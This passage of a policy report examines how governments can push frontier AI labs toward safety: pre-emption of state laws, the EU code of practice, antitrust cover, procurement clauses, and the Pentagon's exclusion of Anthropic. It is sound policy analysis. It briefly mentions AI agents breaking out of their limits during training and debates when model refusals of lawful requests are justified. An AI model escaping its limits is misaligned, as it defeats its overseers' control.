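Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, is probably the biggest thing Washington could offer the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate is weak evidence of what state laws cost a frontier lab because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it rests on CCIA's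 own assumptions and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

A president has trouble making this offer alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

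The federal pressure may still have had some effect. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one before any court had ruled. But a lab would be unwise to count on similar results elsewhere, because another state might defend its law in court and win.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bargain that Congress could enact. Their draft Great American AI Act of 4 June 2026 combined pre-emption with safety rules for the largest models. Trahan presented it as a way to hold developers of the most powerful systems accountable "without smothering American innovation" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to Axios, the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements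 for companies (*What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

The draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. The block would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to the draft text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. For example, a state could have restricted how employers used a model to choose staff, but it could not have told a lab how to test the model during development.

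DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in all three states would be "federalized".

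Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews.

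In return, section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding only weaker state laws and letting states keep or pass stricter ones.

A federal floor is worth much less to a lab than full pre-emption, because the lab may still have to follow several sets of rules. But a floor may be better for getting labs to cooperate, because labs that stay out of voluntary testing still face the threat of new state laws. Full pre-emption raises B but removes that threat, which lowers p.

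Pre-emption is also hard to use as a reward for a particular lab. If Congress blocks a state law, every developer under that law benefits, including those that refuse to let the government test their models. Pre-emption works better as a trade with the whole industry, whose lobbyists might accept federal duties in exchange. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, Congress may not need to give up much to get these measures.

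The offer has become less certain since the November 2026 elections. The Russian news report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) described Republican hopes of passing the summer legislation before the new Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers, meets on 3 January. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments. Both changes make it riskier for a lab to refuse cooperation in the hope that Washington will protect it from the states.

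### Simpler supervision in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The code of practice for those models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting those duties. A lab that refuses to sign must still pay to comply with the Act, so much of C, the cost of taking part, drops out of the participation condition.

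Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a provider can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. A provider that doesn't use the code has to show regulators that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two practical advantages of signing:

- The Commission will concentrate on whether a signatory follows the code, while other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.
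- The Commission may take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

A lab's lawyers can therefore work from a known list of tasks. The code's chapter on safety and security requires the makers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release and report serious incidents. Much of this resembles what leading labs already said they were doing, so signing requires fewer changes from them than from a lab with weaker practices.

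Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment immediately. That was reasonable for companies with new procedures to set up, but it also meant that labs benefited from signing before they had done the work. Since August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models, the benefit has depended on how closely officials check. If they only confirm that each document exists, a lab can keep the benefit by producing paperwork.

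### Cover for cooperation between rivals

Suppose a lab finds that its new model can hack into power stations. It might be willing to delay the release for a month if its competitors did the same, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law. The lab might then release the model because it could not ask the others to wait without legal risk.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even legal cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. That year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had been in place since 2000.

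The legal risk depends on what the labs want to do. Felstead's possible projects include testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot project, so at least some of these projects can happen under current law. A joint pause is much harder to defend because it restricts output, one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. Sharing information can also create legal risk if it reveals prices or product plans.

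The US government could adapt an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which lets companies notify the authorities of a joint research project. If a court later finds that the project broke antitrust law, companies that gave notice generally pay for the actual harm instead of three times that amount. This protection would suit a shared programme to develop better tests, but it would not make an illegal agreement legal.

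The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president or an official acting for him can bring companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" that helps national defence. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. Companies that stay within the agreement then have a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

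The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to delay models that could disable power stations might qualify. Officials would need to set out the threat and define the agreement carefully. For example, they could allow labs to delay the release of models above a specified hacking threshold for up to 30 days while utilities install patches. This would be much easier to supervise than a general permission to coordinate on safety, which would be far too broad.

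Companies could use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. A pause could protect the leading labs' profits and keep a smaller rival off the market. Government supervision reduces this risk, but officials who want their national companies to succeed may be too friendly to them. Publishing the terms, allowing smaller developers to join, and setting a fixed end date would help.

One advantage of antitrust protection over many other incentives is that a lab benefits only if it works with others. The government can also limit the protection to the kind of work it wants.

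### Help with security

A frontier model can be worth stealing, and some of the likely thieves work for foreign governments. A government can use its intelligence to warn a lab that a particular group is trying to recruit the lab's employees or exploit a flaw in its network equipment.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second among its priorities, behind a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. It also recommends joint public and private investment in security that no company could justify commercially.

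The case for spending public money on a lab's security is strongest where a theft would harm other people more than the lab. A lab may lose customers if someone steals its model, but the thief could also remove the safeguards and use the model to attack hospitals or banks. Most of that harm would fall on others, so the lab may spend too little on preventing theft. A government could help pay for a secure facility, or let the lab use one that already exists.

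Some of Gekker's co-authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the paper discloses that those companies could benefit from its recommendations. RAND, the research organisation where other co-authors work, told its outside reviewers about these conflicts and asked them to check whether they had influenced the paper. The recommendations may still be right, but a panel of security specialists is likely to rank security spending highly. A government can't learn from the ranking whether the same money would do more good at CAISI.

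Sharing secrets is also difficult in practice, because officials can give classified information only to people they have cleared, and many researchers at American labs are foreign nationals. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend vetting adapted to people who work with sensitive AI. Without such vetting, a warning may reach a lab's security chief but not the engineers who could act on it.

Security support can also increase L. A lab that depends on a government facility or a steady supply of intelligence has more to lose from a quarrel with that government. A careful lab would want to know in advance whether its access could end because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over a military contract. Officials could reassure labs by guaranteeing urgent warnings to all frontier labs, whether or not they cooperate. That would weaken the reward for taking part, but withholding a warning to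 punish a lab would put the public at risk.

### Money, computing power, land and permits

Research grants mean little to companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres. The money can do more if it goes to the government's testers or to independent researchers. According to Vedomosti, the House legislation would make CAISI permanent in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 budget. Labs would not receive the money, but they might get faster tests from people who understand their models, which would lower C and raise B.

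The leading labs have more computing power than most governments, so they are unlikely to join a programme just to use a public supercomputer, though smaller developers and universities might. Felstead suggests pooling computing power for safety work so that a shortage doesn't cause companies to neglect that work. A government that contributed to such a pool could reserve it for agreed projects and check how participants used it.

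Land and permits matter more to the large labs because a data centre can't open without a site and electricity. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to make federal land available for AI data centres, with conditions on clean energy, labour standards and security. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits for large data-centre projects and opens federal land to them. A project can qualify by committing to spend at least $500 million, and the order does not require the lab using the data centre to accept safety testing.

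A government could add such a safety requirement, but the contract for the site would need to apply it to major tenants as well as the builder. Labs often rent computing power from cloud companies, which build the data centres and apply for the permits. If the requirement applies only to the builder, a lab that trains a model there may escape it.

A data centre lasts much longer than a model, which may be on the market for less than a year. Officials can't easily take back a faster permit once the data centre is built. A lease on public land is more useful here because the government can review it periodically and attach conditions to its renewal.

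### Paying for safety work

A signature is easy to check and announce, so officials may be tempted to reward labs just for signing. To test whether an offer achieves more than a signature, they can ask whether a lab could sign, change nothing about how it develops models and still keep the benefit.

| Offer | What a lab must do to benefit | What the offer mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Audit clause in SB 813 | Have an audit that meets an identified standard | Safety work, if the standard is demanding |
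| Immunity under the RISE Act | Publish documents and keep them up to date | Disclosure |
| Pre-emption | Be subject to the state laws that Congress blocks | Neither safety work nor a signature |
| EU code of practice | Sign and follow the code | A signature at first, then safety work if officials check it |
| Antitrust cover | Carry out an approved joint project | Safety work, if the project is well defined |
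| Security help | Use the help to protect its models | Protection against theft |
| Land and permits | Build or rent a data centre | Construction, unless the government adds conditions |

Governments can improve the weaker offers by granting the benefit in stages. A lab might get a provisional lease when it signs a testing agreement, and a longer one after it has given evaluators early access to two models and fixed the serious problems they found. Officials should not make the benefit depend on a clean test result, because that would give the lab a reason to steer evaluators away from its weaknesses.

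Staged rewards need clear rules for when a government can withdraw them. If an official can cancel a lease because the lab criticised a government policy, the lab will add that risk to qL and may decide to stay out. A right to an independent appeal would make the offer more attractive without weakening the safety condition.

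## Can government purchasing terms make labs safer?

Governments can attach conditions to contracts more easily than to any other benefit, because an agency can refuse to sign until the seller accepts its terms and rarely needs a new law to do so. Procurement leverage means offering or withdrawing government contracts to change how a supplier behaves. An agency can use it to demand more safety from a lab, or to make the lab drop its own limits on how customers use its models. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts for the whole US government, proposed a clause that would have done both.

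### How a purchasing condition works

Suppose an agency will buy only from labs that pass an independent safety audit, and the audit costs a lab $20 million a year. A lab that expects $30 million a year in profit from government sales will pay for it, but a lab that expects $5 million won't unless the audit also attracts private customers. If banks start to prefer audited models and their business adds $18 million a year in profit, the second lab will pay for the audit too.

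Private customers can also benefit from the conditions a government sets. When a lab secures its servers against theft to satisfy an agency, it protects the model that everybody uses. But a rule that keeps federal data separate from other customers' data does nothing for those customers. So a government that wants to make labs safer, and not only its own purchases, has to choose conditions that apply to the lab or the underlying model.

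Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, and that its conditions can change how companies develop their products. The law firm was writing about purchasing guidance from December 2025, which it considered the most significant federal regulation of AI up to then. That guidance was about politics more than safety. It carried out President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but the government could use the same leverage for other goals.

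GSA has unusually strong power to impose new terms because it can send the same contract change to every vendor on its Multiple Award Schedule at once. Agencies buy from approved vendors through the schedule, which had more than $51.5 billion in sales across all goods and services, not only AI, in the 2024 fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January*. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned in April that vendors would have 60 days to accept the AI clause. A vendor that declined would risk its entire schedule contract, because GSA can choose not to extend it.

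A consulting firm that depends on federal work can hardly refuse the government's purchasing terms, but a lab can do so more easily because it may have no schedule contract of its own and may reach agencies only through such firms.

### Terms that could demand more safety

An agency could require a lab to have an outside auditor check whether it follows its own safety policies, and ask to see the full report. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, but only voluntarily. If an agency wrote this promise into a contract, it could stop paying a lab that broke it. The agency would also need a say in who does the audit, because a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

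Security is easier to specify. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for protecting AI models from theft, ranging from one that stops amateurs to one that stops the most capable states. An agency could require a particular level and have independent testers verify it. Cloud companies already accept similar requirements under FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use after a security assessment. The difficulty is choosing the level. RAND's researchers thought the top level was out of reach at the time, and an agency that demanded it would have got no bids.

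A third possible condition is incident reporting. Its value depends mostly on how the contract defines an incident. A lab might have to report only leaks of the agency's data, or it might also have to report cases where its AI agents broke out of their limits during training. The government would learn far more about the lab's safety under the second definition, but the lab would also have to disclose events unrelated to the contract.

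Finally, an agency could require labs to carry insurance against harm to third parties. Because the insurer would have to pay for accidents, it would have a reason to inspect a lab's safeguards and charge careless labs more. This could work well for fairly common harms, such as a model wrongly rejecting benefit claims. It would work badly for catastrophes, because insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and a policy that pays up to $100 million would cover little of an attack that cost billions.

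### The March draft

GSA sent contractors its draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March, three days after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* noticed that the draft echoed the policy at issue in that dispute. The text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained three provisions that would together have overridden a lab's usage policy:

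- The government would get an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.
- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" or conduct analyses because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or the lab.
- The clause would prevail over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement.

Suppose an agency bought a model to summarise public comments on new regulations and later wanted it to build profiles of people who had attended protests. The agency could have used the model this way even if the lab's usage policy forbade it, provided the profiling was legal.

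Under the draft's one exception, labs would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Refusals that a lab had trained into the model could therefore have remained, but the lab might have had to switch off, for government users, any filters it ran separately from the model.

The licence might also have reached beyond federal agencies. The draft defined "Government" as any entity authorised to buy through GSA under certain statutes, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from the schedule. On that reading, a city police department could have had the same rights as a federal agency.

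GSA's terms would have required a lab to set aside some of its own guardrails for the government, but they also included provisions that a safety advocate might support. A contractor would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours and send daily updates until it resolved them. Within seven days, it would have had to tell the government about any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails. Officials would have had the means to oversee and interrupt the system, and the right to test it at any time for bias, truthfulness and safety.

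The draft's right to test was narrower than CAISI's access. It covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so officials could have caught a faulty product but could not have examined an unreleased model or one without safeguards. The draft did not require an outside safety audit or insurance.

### Who should decide what a model is for?

An agency that wants broad rights of use can point out that it is accountable to courts, legislators and voters, while a lab sets its usage policy without being accountable to any of them. If Congress has made an activity legal, it seems odd for a software supplier to forbid it. The agency may also build an emergency-response system around a model, and it can't have the model refuse a request during a flood because the lab changed its policy the week before. Officials cannot predict every use when they sign a contract, and they don't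 want to check a different list of forbidden tasks for each supplier.

A lab, by contrast, may worry that its model is too unreliable for some legal uses. It may know that the model summarises documents reliably but makes serious mistakes when identifying people in poor video footage. An agency could still act on those mistakes, because using an unreliable model is often legal. The lab may also think that the law has fallen behind the technology. For example, officials can sometimes buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Analysing a whole city's movements by hand would take too many staff, but a model could do it cheaply, which would remove a practical limit on surveillance without any change in the law. FedScoop reports Anthropic's position that "all lawful use" terms would have eliminated its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of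 Americans.

A lab's case for restricting how an agency uses its model is strongest when it has evidence that the model is unreliable for the task, because the lab usually knows more about that than the agency does. When they disagree about whether a lawful and technically sound use is right, the agency has the better claim to decide, although the lab can still decline to sell. They could settle some of these disputes by writing a fixed list of forbidden uses into the contract. The agency would know that the list could not change during the contract, and the lab would keep the limits it cares about most. This would not satisfy an agency that objects in principle to any private veto.

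### The June revision

Contractors had two weeks to respond to the March draft. Kelsey Hayes, a lawyer who advises government contractors, told FedScoop that she had never seen anything so substantive go through a routine schedule update. She called the attempt to subordinate vendors' commercial terms "jaw-dropping". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that needlessly burdensome terms could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure.

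GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause to the next schedule update. That update came out on 4 June without the clause (Federal Schedules, *GSA MAS Refresh 32*, 2026). On 17 June GSA published a new version of the clause, which Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins compare with the first in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
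|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Refusals based on a vendor's policy | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Conflicts with a vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Foreign AI components | Forbidden | Incidental components allowed if they create no risk of foreign control |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | A duty to ensure it |
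| Changes for a single order | The parties could revise several paragraphs, including the licence | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |

Under the June draft, the agency in the earlier example would have had no right to use its comment-summarising model to profile protesters, because the order didn't mention them. But the clause took precedence over vendors' terms. If the order had listed profiling protesters as a purpose, the licence would have covered it and would probably have overridden the lab's usage policy. The lab could have protected itself by reading the order and declining it, but Pullin and colleagues point out that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

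The neutrality rule gave officials another way to challenge a lab's limits. If a model refused to answer a question about a contested medical treatment, an official might have treated the refusal as ideological bias. For this reason, Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to discuss safety guardrails with their AI providers and to keep a record of government users' requests that the models declined.

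Industry preferred the June draft but still objected to it. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the draft's obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The maker of a downloadable model may have no contract with the people who run it. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

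The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the clause's precedence over labs' terms mainly because most contractors buy access to somebody else's model and can't force the lab to change its standard terms. The coalition asked GSA to let the clause override only terms about the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, which would have left most usage policies intact. It also asked for protection for contractors when a lab refused to cooperate. These companies have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but they are right that a contractor can't promise changes that only the lab can make.

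### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026 as a "class deviation", an approved departure from its published regulations. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but FedScoop found no dates for it (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

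Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) stresses that the clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements. FedScoop's summary of the changes does not mention a return of the "any lawful" licence or the rule against refusals. GSA also replaced the neutrality duty with "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective.

Officials can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and they can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy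 & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks officials still have some room to "force the hand of a vendor". But he welcomed the firmer power to suspend a model, because AI tools often behave unexpectedly. Both concerns are reasonable, since an agency that can quickly stop using a dangerous model can use the same power to punish a lab for a political disagreement.

Several of the safety terms survived. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens guardrails. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, they must also provide a way for officials to intervene and a summary of the steps the system recorded. They don't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

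GSA narrowed these terms considerably. The clause applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Subcontractors have duties only if they handle that data. Nvidia had asked for this approach, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The 72-hour rule now covers only incidents that may affect government data. If a criminal used the same model to plan an attack on a hospital, the rule would not require the lab to report it unless government data was also at risk.

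These changes made the clause more workable, but also mainly a data-protection rule for one customer. It gives a lab little reason to train its models differently or protect them better from theft. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had said the March draft "has issues". She told FedScoop that the final version was an improvement and that the government had gone too long without adequate AI protections.

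### Where the leverage runs out

The government is often a small customer. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, a contract the size of Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon deal would provide at most 1% of a year's revenue. A lab might accept extra paperwork for that, but it probably wouldn't delay its main product. The government has more influence than the contract's value suggests when other customers choose to follow its lead or are required to, as Pentagon contractors are once the Pentagon bars a lab.

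Purchasing terms don't affect labs that sell the government nothing, such as DeepSeek. Strict terms could even lead careless labs to stop selling to the government and sell only to other customers, leaving it with careful labs that could easily meet the conditions. The government would then use safer models, but the public would be exposed to the same dangerous ones as before. Exemptions create further gaps. According to Crowell & Moring, the December 2025 guidance excluded national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences. A safety condition with those exemptions would miss most military uses as well as models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

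An agency has the fewest substitutes for the most capable models. If one lab's model finds far more software flaws than any other, an agency that refuses to buy it leaves its own systems less secure. The lab knows this, so it may not believe the agency's threat to walk away. The Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model after barring the company, which suggests how hard it can be for a buyer to give up a leading product. A lab's threat to walk away is also less believable when a rival will accept the terms it refused.

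The government also has less leverage over a lab when it buys through contractors. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors remain responsible under the final clause even when they don't control the underlying model. They may depend on the lab for information about changes and incidents. A small contractor can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the lab may hardly notice the loss. GSA would have more influence if it negotiated directly with the few labs whose models most contractors use.

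Contracts are an especially weak way to settle public questions such as how far the government may surveil its citizens. The people under surveillance aren't parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. If one lab forbids the practice, the agency can look for another supplier, and a later administration can renegotiate the terms. The public may not know the terms. Tillipman told FedScoop that much of the Pentagon's contract language on AI had not been public, so GSA's March draft was the first real attempt at such rules that outsiders could examine. Even that draft would have let an agency and a contractor revise the licence for a single order, so two agencies using the same model could have had different limits on surveillance.

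## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what have the courts decided?

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company refused to allow its AI model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national-security systems. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. It won in San Francisco in August but lost in Washington in September, so its products remain barred from Pentagon work.

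### The contract and the new terms

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

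Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the department to keep to the contract.

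In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

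Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, that surveillance law had fallen behind AI, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

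The emails stayed polite, but both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

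Hegseth also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The evidence that he made this threat is strong. Heck described it in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Lin also cited the public statement that Amodei issued two days after the meeting.

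In that statement Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations but could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

### The president's order and the designations

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

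A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements for its civilian planes. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

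Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within days the Treasury had also stopped using Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law. The same day he made a second determination under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers federal purchasing more widely, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

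On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What is known of rivals' terms

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026). Hegseth's January instruction applied to every supplier, so if OpenAI's contract followed it, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose.

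Judge Lin's order quotes an internal memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's terms, but it does not set out the terms themselves. OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so his memo is weak evidence of how well the layer works. The layer's value would depend on whether it could block a request and whether the Pentagon could switch it off. If it could block lawful requests, the Pentagon might have the same objection to it as to Anthropic's restrictions.

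Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that Anthropic's rivals had not asked for the same limits, but it does not show what Google, xAI or anyone else had agreed to for classified work. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

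### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military lawfully uses a model. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

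The Pentagon could make this argument even if it wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic prohibited. The radio station WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. But people could disagree about what both prohibitions cover. For example, a missile-defence system may have to fire before anyone can approve each shot. If Anthropic considered that lethal autonomous warfare and the Pentagon did not, officers would need to know before an attack whose interpretation applied.

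Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of these lines. They may have meant this as a concession, since it allowed exceptions. But a commander under attack would hardly have time to get a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

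The Pentagon was also worried about the model itself. Inspecting a model can't reveal every request it will refuse. Government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates physical hardware. Another government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said at a March hearing that Anthropic might go beyond raising objections and "manipulate the software", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

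A refusal could endanger an operation even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. Suppose an officer uses a model to plan the evacuation of Americans from a city under attack and asks it to work out where they are from phone records. The model might misclassify this as surveillance and refuse. Testing would reduce the risk but can't cover every situation. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to test models thoroughly and keep alternatives ready, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because any lab's model might refuse unexpectedly. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

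Michael was still defending the designation on 20 November. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have meant the older terms, since Anthropic had offered to drop most of its restrictions in a deal the two sides never completed.

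### Anthropic's case

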